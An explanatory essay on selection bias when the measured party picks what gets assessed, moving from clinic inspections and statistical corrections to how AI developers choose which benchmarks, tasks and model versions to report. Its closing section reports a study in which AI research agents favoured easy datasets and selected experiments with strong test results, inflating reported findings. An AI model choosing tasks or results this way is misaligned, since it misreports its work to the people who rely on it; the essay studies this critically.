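The cheapest check needs a register with some facts about every unit, such as each clinic's size, staffing and distance from town. For each characteristic, the inspector calculates a standardised difference:

standardised difference = (sample mean − population mean) ÷ population standard deviation

Dividing the difference between the sample and the population by the standard deviation puts kilometres and numbers of nurses on the same scale. In *Enhancing the Generalizability of Impact Studies in Education*, a guide for the US Department of Education, Tipton and Olsen (2022) illustrate the method with an invented study of a reading programme that 40 schools agreed to join. At the average school in the study, 12.0% of pupils spoke a language other than English at home, compared with 17.7% in the target population. The standard deviation was 11.5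 percentage points, so the standardised difference was −0.50. The schools in the study were also larger than the population average, by 0.44 standard deviations. According to the guide, a regression can safely adjust for differences smaller than about 0.25.

A dozen such differences are hard to judge together, so Elizabeth Tipton, one of the guide's authors, proposed a single measure called the generalisability index. Slides published by the World Bank (2020) give the steps. The analyst first fits a logistic regression that estimates, from a site's characteristics, the probability that it is in the study. She then compares how these probabilities are distributed in the sample and in the population. If she sorts the sites into bands by probability, and a band holds a share s of the sample and a share p of the population, the index is approximately:

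index = sum over all bands of √(s × p)

The generalizability index equals 1 if the sample and the population have the same share in every band, and 0 if they have no band in common. For a study of about 40 schools, Tipton and Olsen consider a sample with a value above 0.90 about as similar to the population as a random one would be. They advise reweighting between 0.50 and 0.90, and advise against drawing conclusions about the population below 0.50. The invented study scored 0.82. The upper threshold is a rule of thumb that rises with the size of the study, because larger random samples resemble the population more closely. With 20 characteristics, it is 0.90 for 40 schools and 0.97 for 120.

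A sample can have a high index and still be badly biased. Suppose the inspector could calculate the index from the outcome itself, and 90% of the listed clinics pass, compared with 60% of all clinics. The index is then √(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93, which looks high on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the reported pass rate is 30 points too high. More than 95% of random draws of 20 clinics would score above 0.97 on this one characteristic, but a reader has to know which threshold applies to recognise 0.93 as a warning.

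### What reweighting can repair

If the sample contains too many units of one kind, the analyst can give those units less weight. Suppose 80 of the 200 clinics are in towns and 120 are rural, and 60 of each kind pass. The authority's list has 16 town clinics and four rural ones.

If the authority preferred town clinics only because they were easy to reach, and took whichever came to mind, the inspector could expect 12 of the 16 town clinics and two of the other four to pass, or 70% overall. She can then remove the bias by weighting each group by its true share of the population, which gives 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%.

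But 18 of the listed clinics passed, say 15 in towns and three in rural areas. The same weights now give 0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 75%, or 82.5%. Location accounted for only 7.5 of the 30 points. The other 22.5 remain because the authority listed better-than-average clinics of both kinds. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the four rural clinics now carry 60% of the weight. The estimate has about as much random error as one from an equally weighted sample of ten.

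If the list had contained no rural clinics, the inspector would have had nothing to give more weight to. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, uses the term "coverage error" for this situation, in which part of the population has no counterpart in the sample. She also shows how bias survives when an analyst matches the sample on too few characteristics. Suppose a reading programme's effect depends on a school's earlier test scores and on its share of minority pupils. If the sample matches the population on test scores alone, the remaining bias is:

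bias = change in effect per point of minority share × (minority share in sample − minority share in population)

Matching averages may not be enough either. A sample of only middling schools can have the same average score as a population of weak and strong ones. If the programme works best in middling schools, the sample will overstate its effect.

Tipton therefore recommends matching on the averages and spread of many characteristics. She argues that a sample balanced on many recorded characteristics is often roughly balanced on unrecorded ones too. This is a reasonable hope when researchers choose the schools without knowing how each will respond, but much less reasonable when the measured party chooses after seeing the results. Even for ordinary school studies, Tipton and Olsen advise treating the index as an upper limit on how similar the sample is on unrecorded characteristics, because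 recruiters who used the recorded ones to pick schools will have matched those best.

They also recommend recording refusals and the reasons for them, because public data rarely include the reasons. In their invented study, 70 of 110 eligible schools declined, most often because they had recently changed leadership or had committed to another reading programme. If many schools had instead said they lacked the resources to run the programme under study well, the schools that joined would probably be better resourced than average, and an analyst could expect the study to overstate the effect.

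The Reading First comparison gave researchers a rare chance to test these adjustments on a real bias, because they had an estimate for the whole population to check against. *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias* examined reweighting by group, regression, and weights based on each district's estimated probability of taking part, using both a small and a larger set of district characteristics. In *How Much Can External Validity Bias Be Reduced*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2017) asked whether public data on district size, urban location and economic disadvantage would be enough. If not, they wrote, evaluators might need more detailed data or random selection of sites.

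It remains unclear whether public data can remove the error of 0.10 standard deviations. The team's conference abstract does not answer the question. *Testing Different Methods of Improving the External Validity of Impact Evaluations*, the project description published by the funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, says that the team tested whether regression and weighting could "close the gap" but gives no figures. Olsen (2022), the curriculum vitae of one of the researchers, lists no paper on it. Opower's letters are a discouraging precedent, since reweighting by household characteristics removed almost none of the error in Allcott's prediction for the later sites.

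### Drawing an independent random sample

An assessor who can inspect units that the measured party did not choose has a much stronger test. She needs a complete register of units to draw from, permission to visit them, and money for the visits.

Suppose 80 of 100 nominated units pass, compared with 60 of 100 units that the assessor drew by lot. If the nominated units were no better than the rest, both groups would have the same underlying pass rate, best estimated as 140 out of 200, or 70%. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.065. The observed difference of 0.20 is 3.1 standard errors (z = 3.1), and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 500 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 8 to 32 percentage points.

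The random sample also estimates the true pass rate, which is usually what the assessor wanted to know. She can keep the nominated units in the estimate because, as Tipton notes, a population average is the average of the observed units plus the average of the rest, each weighted by its share of the population. The inspector could draw 20 clinics at random from the 180 that the authority left out. If 11 of them passed, she would estimate the overall rate as 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 55% = 58.5%, close to the true 60%.

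Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. For pass rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of units needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the rates being compared are 70% and 60%, the terms in the square brackets are 1.32 and 0.56, and the formula gives 356.

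| Pass rate among nominated units | Pass rate in the population | Units needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 32 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |
| 65% | 60% | 1,471 |

With 100 units in each group, the assessor has about a 32% chance of detecting a gap of ten points. If she finds no significant difference, she has not shown that the list was fair, and she should report the confidence interval so that readers can see how large a gap she might have missed. A gap is easier to detect when the nominated sample is very large. If a company has handed over 50,000 records, the assessor knows their pass rate almost exactly, and 172 random records are enough to detect a ten-point gap.

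The test loses power if the measured party can also influence the random sample. Suppose the assessor draws 100 units, of which 60 would pass and 40 would fail, and half of the failing ones refuse to take part. She sees 60 passes among 80 units, or 75%. If 80 of 100 nominated units passed, the difference is five points and z is 0.8. The difference is small because both samples are biased towards units that pass.

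Random selection still helps when some sites refuse. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary* reports evidence that, even when a large share of sites decline, researchers get less biased estimates by drawing sites at random, or by balancing their known characteristics, than by choosing them purposively. This may not carry over to clinic inspections, because a manager with empty shelves knows what an inspector would find, whereas schools that decline to join a study seldom know what effect the programme would have had on their pupils.

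The chosen group and the random group also need to be measured the same way. In Flint, the city and the independent researchers gave residents different instructions, so selection may not explain the whole gap between their lead readings. For the same reason, independent evaluators who rerun an AI developer's tests have to match the original test conditions. The timing of the measurements also matters. If the authority picked clinics that had done well last month, some of them were lucky and will do worse this month. Fresh visits to both groups would show how much better the chosen clinics are, but would understate how much last month's reported results exceeded that month's average. To measure that difference, the assessor needs last month's results for a random group.

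### Bounding what nobody observed

An assessor who knows how many units are missing can work out how wrong a result could be, even if she can't observe any more of them. Suppose she has observed 70% of the units and 80% of those succeeded. The observed successes are then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the whole population. The overall rate would be 56% if every unobserved unit failed, and 56% + 30% = 86% if every one succeeded. The true rate must lie between those figures, however the sample was chosen.

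The economist Charles Manski made intervals like this the starting point for dealing with missing data. He reasoned that the data contain nothing about the outcomes of missing units, so any single figure for the population depends on an assumption about them. A reader should first see what the data establish without such an assumption, then how much each assumption narrows the interval. Stronger assumptions narrow it more, but fewer readers will believe them.

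| Assumption about the unobserved 30% | Their success rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 56% to 86% |
| They do no better than the observed units | 0% to 80% | 56% to 80% |
| They do no better, but at least half as well | 40% to 80% | 68% to 80% |
| They do exactly as well | 80% | 80% |

An assessor who suspects favourable selection can reasonably assume that the missing units do no better than the ones she saw. This assumption would be wrong if an authority had listed its leakiest clinics in the hope of getting money for repairs. Someone who reports 80% without comment is making the strongest assumption in the table, and may not realise it.

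The widest interval is as wide as the unobserved share of the population. For the 20 nominated clinics out of 200, the overall pass rate could be anything from 9% to 99%. Refusals from a random sample leave less uncertainty. When the inspector drew 20 clinics by lot and five managers declined, she found 11 passes in 15 visits. The number of passes among all 20 must therefore be between 11 and 16, or 55% to 80%. Only a quarter of her sample is unknown, but she still has to allow for sampling error, because 20 random clinics differ somewhat from the full 200.

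Bounds can show that a claim is false. Suppose an organisation says that over 90% of its units succeed, and the assessor has seen 70% of them, with a success rate of 80%. Even if every unseen unit succeeded, the overall rate would be only 86%. More often, the bounds are too wide to settle an argument. If a second organisation has also shown 70% of its units, with a success rate of 70%, its overall rate lies between 49% and 79%. The first organisation's lies between 56% and 86%, so either could have the higher success rate.

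When an outcome, such as the amount of lead in water, has no natural maximum, a single missing reading could raise the average by any amount. The median is safer because it depends only on how many units lie above and below it. If 70% of the units are observed, the overall median must lie between about the 29th and 71st percentiles of the observed values, however extreme the missing ones are.

All these calculations need a count of the missing units. If a software team supplies 80 successes but doesn't say how many tasks it tried, the assessor has no denominator. The overall success rate could be close to 100% or close to zero, and she can't calculate useful bounds until she has a list of the attempts.

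### How strong would hidden selection have to be?

Worst-case bounds treat every unobserved unit as a possible total failure, which few people believe. Sensitivity analysis instead starts with the adjusted estimate and calculates how much additional selection would change the conclusion.

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, developed such a method for trials whose participants volunteer. The analyst compares the volunteers with the target population on recorded characteristics. For each one, she multiplies the difference in averages by the amount that the treatment effect changes with that characteristic, which she estimates within the trial. The sum is the bias that recorded characteristics explain. The unrecorded part enters through a selection ratio, which Andrews and Oster call Ψ (psi):

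effect in the population ≈ effect in the trial − Ψ × bias explained by recorded characteristics

If Ψ is 1, unrecorded characteristics add no bias and the ordinary adjustment is right. If Ψ is 2, they add as much bias as the recorded ones, in the same direction. If Ψ is 0, they exactly cancel the bias from the recorded characteristics, and if Ψ is negative, they more than cancel it.

One example is a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre. About half the workers volunteered, and the researchers used a lottery to decide which eligible volunteers would work from home. Those workers' performance rose by 0.271 on the study's scale. Volunteers spent an average of 112 minutes a day commuting, compared with 97 for the whole workforce, and 20% had children, compared with 16%. Adjusting for these and other recorded differences raised the estimate to 0.289, so the trial had apparently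 understated the effect by 0.018. With Ψ between 1 and 2, the effect for the whole workforce would be between 0.289 and 0.309.

The effect would be zero only if Ψ were −14.7. Unrecorded characteristics would have to create a bias in the opposite direction from the recorded ones, large enough to make the total bias almost 15 times the size of the recorded part. Andrews and Oster consider that implausible, partly because they recorded commuting time and children, which are likely to be among the main reasons for wanting to work from home.

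The conclusion depends mostly on that last argument. The ratio is large mainly because the recorded bias is small, and the recorded bias would also be small if the firm had recorded the wrong things. If it had recorded only the workers' birthdays, the adjustment would have been close to zero and the required ratio enormous, but that should not have reassured anyone. The formula is also an approximation for weak selection, meaning that a worker's characteristics have little effect on the chance of volunteering. Selection can be weak in this sense even when half the workforce volunteers.

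Andrews and Oster analyse a special case that fits a measured party well, in which the selector chooses units by the outcome they expect. Recorded and unrecorded characteristics then influence selection in the same proportions as they influence the outcome, and Ψ equals the share of variation in the outcome that all these characteristics explain, divided by the share that the recorded ones explain. If the assessor's register explains 10% of the variation and everything the party knows explains 40%, Ψ is 4, and the ordinary adjustment removes only a quarter of the bias.

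The same arithmetic applies to a pass rate. Reweighting the clinics by location removed 7.5 points of a 30-point bias, so the ratio of total bias to bias removed was again 4. An inspector who considered ratios between 1 and 2, as Andrews and Oster did for the call centre, would have reported a range of 75% to 82.5% and missed the true rate of 60%. Ratios between 1 and 5 would have given a range of 52.5% to 82.5%, which includes the true rate. She could not have learned which ratios to consider from the 20 clinics. She would have had to judge how much the authority knew about its clinics that was missing from her register, and how freely it used that knowledge.

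### Comparing units by how much influence the party had

A measured party usually has more control over the choice of some units than others. For example, an authority may have proposed some clinics, had the right to veto others, and learned of a few visits only when the inspector arrived. If the assessor recorded how each unit was chosen, she can check whether results are better where the party had more influence over the choice.

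Suppose an inspector has visited 60 clinics run by a larger authority.

| How the clinic entered the sample | Visited | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority proposed it | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| The inspector proposed it and the authority could object | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| The inspector chose it and the authority had no say | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Overall, 80% of the clinics passed. If influence made no difference, a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear about three times in 100 (z = 2.2 in a standard test for trend). The least suspect estimate is the 60% pass rate among clinics that the authority could not influence, but it is very imprecise because it is based on only ten visits.

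Unlike a separate random sample, this comparison can mislead because the clinics were not assigned to the groups at random. The inspector may have chosen her ten because they were close to her office, in a district that has trouble recruiting nurses. Their pass rate would then be lower even if the authority had proposed its 30 clinics at random. She can compare similar clinics across the three groups, but with only ten clinics in one group, she will find few comparable pairs. The absence of a trend is also weak evidence of fairness. If the authority knew the dates of all 60 visits, it could have prepared every clinic, including those it had not proposed.

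The test is most convincing when something outside both parties' control determines who has influence. Zou's study of air pollution had this advantage because the federal calendar set which days counted. A veto that lapsed halfway through an inspection programme, or a computer fault that stopped advance notices from going out for a week, could give an assessor a similar comparison on a smaller scale. She would still have to check what else changed at the same time.

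### A sample that matches on everything recorded

The authority's original list had too many town clinics. If the authority knows the inspector will compare its list with the register, it can easily produce one that has the right number of each kind of clinic and still shows a 90% pass rate.

| | Town clinics | Rural clinics | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 clinics | 80, of which 60 pass | 120, of which 60 pass | 60% |
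| Original list of 20 | 16, of which 15 pass | 4, of which 3 pass | 90% |
| Matched list of 20 | 8, of which 8 pass | 12, of which 10 pass | 90% |

Town clinics make up 40% of both the matched list and the population, so the standardised difference is zero, the generalisability index is 1, and reweighting leaves the pass rate at 90%. The bias is still 30 points, and comparing locations cannot reveal any of it.

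More columns in the register would make the authority's task harder but not impossible. It has 60 passing clinics of each kind to choose from and needs only 18 in all. If the passing clinics include large and small, near and remote ones, it can look for a combination that matches on those features too. A very close match could make an inspector suspect that the list was not drawn at random, because about one random draw in five would contain exactly eight town clinics, but hardly any would match the population exactly on ten unrelated features. The match would not be evidence of favouritism, though, since an honest official who had worked hard to make the list representative would produce the same result. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, show more generally that a deliberately chosen subset can be very hard to tell from a random one.

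The inspector sees odds of 9 to 1, which are the true odds of a pass multiplied by the degree of favouritism. They could come from true odds of 9 to 1 and no favouritism, from odds of 1.5 to 1 and sixfold favouritism, or from even odds and ninefold favouritism. All three would produce the same 18 passes and two failures, in the same proportions of town and rural clinics, so no test of these results can tell them apart. With a longer list from the same authority, she could estimate the product more precisely, but she still couldn't separate the two factors. To do that, she needs to know how some of the clinics that the authority left out would have done.

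## How AI developers choose the benchmarks and tasks they report

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores that it selected and measured itself, so the measured party is also the assessor. But many of the benchmarks are public, so once the model is on sale, outsiders can often repeat the company's tests and, unlike an inspector with a nominated list, run some that it left out.

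### Which benchmarks appear in an announcement

Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gaps between their scores on different benchmarks are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer of one model runs both on 20 benchmarks and publishes the eight on which its own model compares best. Even if every published score is accurate, the developer's model will lead by an average of 2.8 points, and nearly nine times out of ten it will be ahead on all eight.

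Real models have strengths and weaknesses that a developer could exploit in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a single capability score for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

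Developers also have plenty of benchmarks to choose from. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in 11 leading developers' main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common, a translated general-knowledge test called MMMLU, appeared in 24.5%. A reader comparing two models may therefore find few scores in common.

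Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to test its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding benchmark, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning. A developer can then use a good programming score in place of a reasoning score that it did not publish.

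This is evidence that developers have a lot of freedom, but it doesn't show that they use it to hide poor results. In terms of the covariance formula, the study measured which benchmarks developers included but not how the models scored on the rest. The low overlap also has innocent explanations. A model that interprets video needs different tests from one that only writes text, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of that year's releases. The study also left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers often report further results.

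In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Anthropic's best model on the other four, but he had no scores to check. He also found that companies chose their comparisons selectively. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, when prompted to reason step by step, but compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such prompts. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 with GPT-4's original scores from a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released better versions.

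Chan thinks companies' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but that their headline conclusions mislead. He also warns against assuming deceit, because outsiders often struggle to find out which version of a rival's model to test.

### Which tasks the score covers

A developer can also run only part of a benchmark. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a described problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

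OpenAI disclosed the same omission when it announced GPT-4.1 in 2025. It left out 23 tasks because their solutions would not run on its computers, and said the reported score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the model failed all 23. The table gives this worst case for two other models, along with the best case, in which a model solves every omitted task.

| Model | Tasks run | Reported score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
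|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra computing | 489 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.0% |

The omissions could therefore have raised these scores by at most 3.4 points. This is small compared with the 30 points among the clinics, because the developers left out less than 5% of the tasks. But companies compete over smaller differences. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks in August 2025, the same week that OpenAI announced GPT-5. GPT-5 would have kept its lead on the full set only if it had solved at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks. The published lead of 0.4 points was too small to rank the two models anyway, because a score near 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

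### The case for leaving tasks out

If a task's reference solution fails on the developer's computers, every model will fail the task too. Counting it as a failure lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the model. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, typically because the tests need network access or the software versions clash. It says this practice is fairly common among developers.

This kind of exclusion does little harm if the developer applies the same rule to every task before seeing the model's answers, because the rule then depends on the reference solution and not on whether the model succeeded. Some bias can remain, since tasks with complicated software requirements may also be harder than average. Anthropic fixed the problem that led to the exclusion and used all 500 tasks for its later releases.

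SWE-bench Verified was made by excluding unsuitable tasks from a larger benchmark. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reported that 93 software developers helped screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-4o, using the best open-source supporting software, solved 33.2% of the final set, while the same software had scored 16% on the original benchmark. If many of the discarded tasks were impossible to solve as written, the higher figure is the fairer measure of the model.

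The screening also changed the target population. Epoch AI considers it necessary but says it leaves a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", with clear problem descriptions and unambiguous solutions. Of the 500 tasks, 196 should take a person less than 15 minutes and only 45 should take more than an hour. The score is therefore less useful to a company considering a model for large, poorly documented projects than to one with a backlog of small, well-described faults.

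A search for broken tasks can introduce bias if it starts from the model's failures. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a specific implementation.

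That amounts to 82 faulty tasks. Suppose a model solves all 362 tasks outside the audit and none of the 138 inside it, for a score of 72.4%. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would raise its score to 362 out of 418, or 86.6%. But nobody in this example has checked the tasks it passed for faults, and some of those may have tests that accept bad repairs. Michigan's officials made a similar mistake if they examined only Flint's high lead readings for reasons to exclude them.

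OpenAI stopped using the benchmark instead of publishing a corrected score of this kind. This avoids a one-sided correction but also removes a point of comparison with its rivals and its own earlier models. Opinions also differ on how many tasks are faulty. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks (25 to 50) were invalid, and that a looser standard would put the figure nearer the lower end. A developer that sets its own standard can therefore change the score considerably without removing any task that an expert would insist on keeping.

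### Which version of a model gets the score

Developers usually train several variants of a model before they release one. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The site also lets developers test unreleased variants in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there leading up to its Llama 4 release.

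If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will typically be about two standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 10 rating points, a developer that published the highest rating would gain about 20 points without having a better model, while a rival that tested only one variant would gain nothing on average.

The site's operators replied that a company cannot simply quote its best private result, because under their rules they publish a rating only for the model the company releases to the public. They also objected to the study's simulations and some of its numbers, and said private testing was open to other developers.

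The reply is a good answer to the problem of luck, as long as the released model's rating comes from new votes. A variant that came first by chance will tend to fall back when other visitors judge it. New votes don't remove real differences between the variants, though. If one wins because visitors like its long, cheerful answers, it will keep winning on the site. Learning what kind of answer earns votes may be useful product research for the developer, but the higher rating would be poor evidence that the model is better at, say, mathematics.

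Llama 4 also showed that a rating can belong to a different version from the one people receive. Meta's announcement quoted a high rating for what it labelled an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta offered a different version for download. The site's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors who worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, so they also had a stake in the dispute.

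### When a developer pays for the test

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled. The funding became public in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved roughly a quarter of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check.

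A company can benefit from seeing test problems even if it never trains on them. Its staff might favour methods that suit those problems, or stop adjusting a model when its score on them looks good. The held-out tasks can reveal such an advantage, because a model whose score was inflated this way should do worse on them. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small advantage. If the true success rate on both sets is 25%, the difference between the scores on 50 held-out problems and 240 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

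The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or might have run a different set of problems, since Epoch's test used 290 and an earlier edition had 180. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had previewed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access.

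Benchmark builders can also bias a benchmark against particular models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of the candidate questions, and the organisers keep only those that B fails. B then scores zero. If A's successes are unrelated to B's, A still scores 50% and looks much better.

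A filter of this kind helps produce a hard test, as intended. It does not distort comparisons between later models that were not used in the filter, unless some of them closely resemble the original five, but it exaggerates how much those later models improve on the five. Wohnig and colleagues use this and other faults to argue for a new testing platform that they are building.

### Successes without a list of attempts

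Developers also announce individual achievements, such as a proof of an open conjecture. These don't come from a fixed set of tasks unless someone compiles one. Epoch AI compiled a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, the official run solved two, and all attempts together solved five.

One run solved 3% of the list, while repeated attempts together solved 7%. Readers can calculate both figures because they know about the unsolved problems.

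In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Such checking is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails. Even if all 722 manuscripts were correct, the success rate could be 72% or 0.7%, depending on whether the model had tried 1,000 problems or 100,000.

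Some claims do not depend on the number of attempts. One correct proof of an open problem shows that the model can produce new mathematics. But a mathematician who wants to know whether the model is likely to solve her own problem needs a list of all the attempts. She would also want to know who chose the problems, and whether a person selected the manuscripts after reading a larger batch. A total of 722 could include many easy results and a few difficult ones, so she would learn little from a single success rate unless the list also recorded how hard each problem was.

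### What outside checks have found

Independent tests give some reason to trust the scores that developers publish. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
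| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement seems rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their results by letting a model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer.

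Epoch's test could have missed small exaggerations. Its standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so it could flag a single model only if the published score and Epoch's differed by about four to six points. Pooling the models makes it possible to detect slightly smaller exaggerations. This excludes Mistral, which had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Among the other seven models, six published scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is roughly 1 point, so chance could easily explain the difference, and an average exaggeration of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

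A rerun of a published test would not reveal a poor score on a benchmark that the developer had left out, just as a recount at the nominated clinics would not cover the other clinics. GPQA Diamond is particularly unlikely to be left out, because it was the second most popular benchmark in the survey of 2025 announcements and its absence would attract attention. If a model had seen the questions in training, both its published score and Epoch's would be too high.

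Ho and colleagues came closer to testing for selection, because they compared benchmarks that developers reported with benchmarks that they did not. Their statistical model assumes that a score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine that at least one of eight developers had reported and ten that none had. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If developers had trained their models for the reported benchmarks, or had reported only those on which their models did well, the estimates from that group should be higher.

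It was higher by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the rates the study estimates for leading models. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups, using each of 20 ways of fixing the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

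With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The statistical model also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so if every developer trained its models for a benchmark and all the models gained equally, the benchmark would mostly look easier and the models' estimated capability would hardly change.

How the researchers grouped the benchmarks may matter more for selective reporting. They counted a benchmark as reported for all models if any of the eight developers had ever reported it. Suppose OpenAI and Google each report benchmarks that suit their own models. Both sets go into the same group, so each company's weaker results on the other's benchmarks offset its advantage on its own. A sharper test would compare each developer's results on the benchmarks it reported with its results on those that only its rivals reported.

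Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employed two of the study's five authors. The researchers reported the gap of 0.12 units even though it was not significant, and they published their code, so others can repeat the test with more benchmarks. For now, the two checks are evidence against widespread false reporting and against very large general inflation of popular scores. How much a company gains by leaving out its weaker results remains largely unmeasured.

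### AI research agents that choose their own benchmarks

Some AI systems now plan experiments, run them and write up the results, so the system itself may choose the benchmark. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, and built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty for it. They gave the datasets meaningless names so that neither system could recognise a popular benchmark from its training.

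Each system had to choose four datasets for evaluating a new method. In one version, the researchers also supplied the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. They shuffled the list in every run and ran each system 1,000 times with the scores and 1,000 times without.

The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in about a third of its plans. When it had access to the previous scores, it chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time. Without them, it did so 18.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. Suppose a method scores 90% on the easiest level and 10 points less on each level after that. Its average score would be 70% if the system chose evenly across the levels, but about 77% with the choices the system made when it had the previous scores.

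Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, and it did much the same without the previous scores. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, this introduced no bias towards easy tasks. If a user listed the easiest datasets first, taking the first four would inflate the result.

Both systems made these choices before running their experiments, so neither could have picked the datasets on which its own method had already done well. The AI Scientist v2 may have tended to choose datasets with high scores because they looked reliable or well studied. Luo and colleagues found more direct selection later in the process, when both systems try several versions of an experiment and use an automatic scoring step to decide which one to write up. The researchers gave that step five candidates,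 then swapped the test results so that the candidates with the worst training results had the best test results. The scoring step still tended to choose candidates with strong test results, so the systems could try many methods on the test data and report a lucky one.

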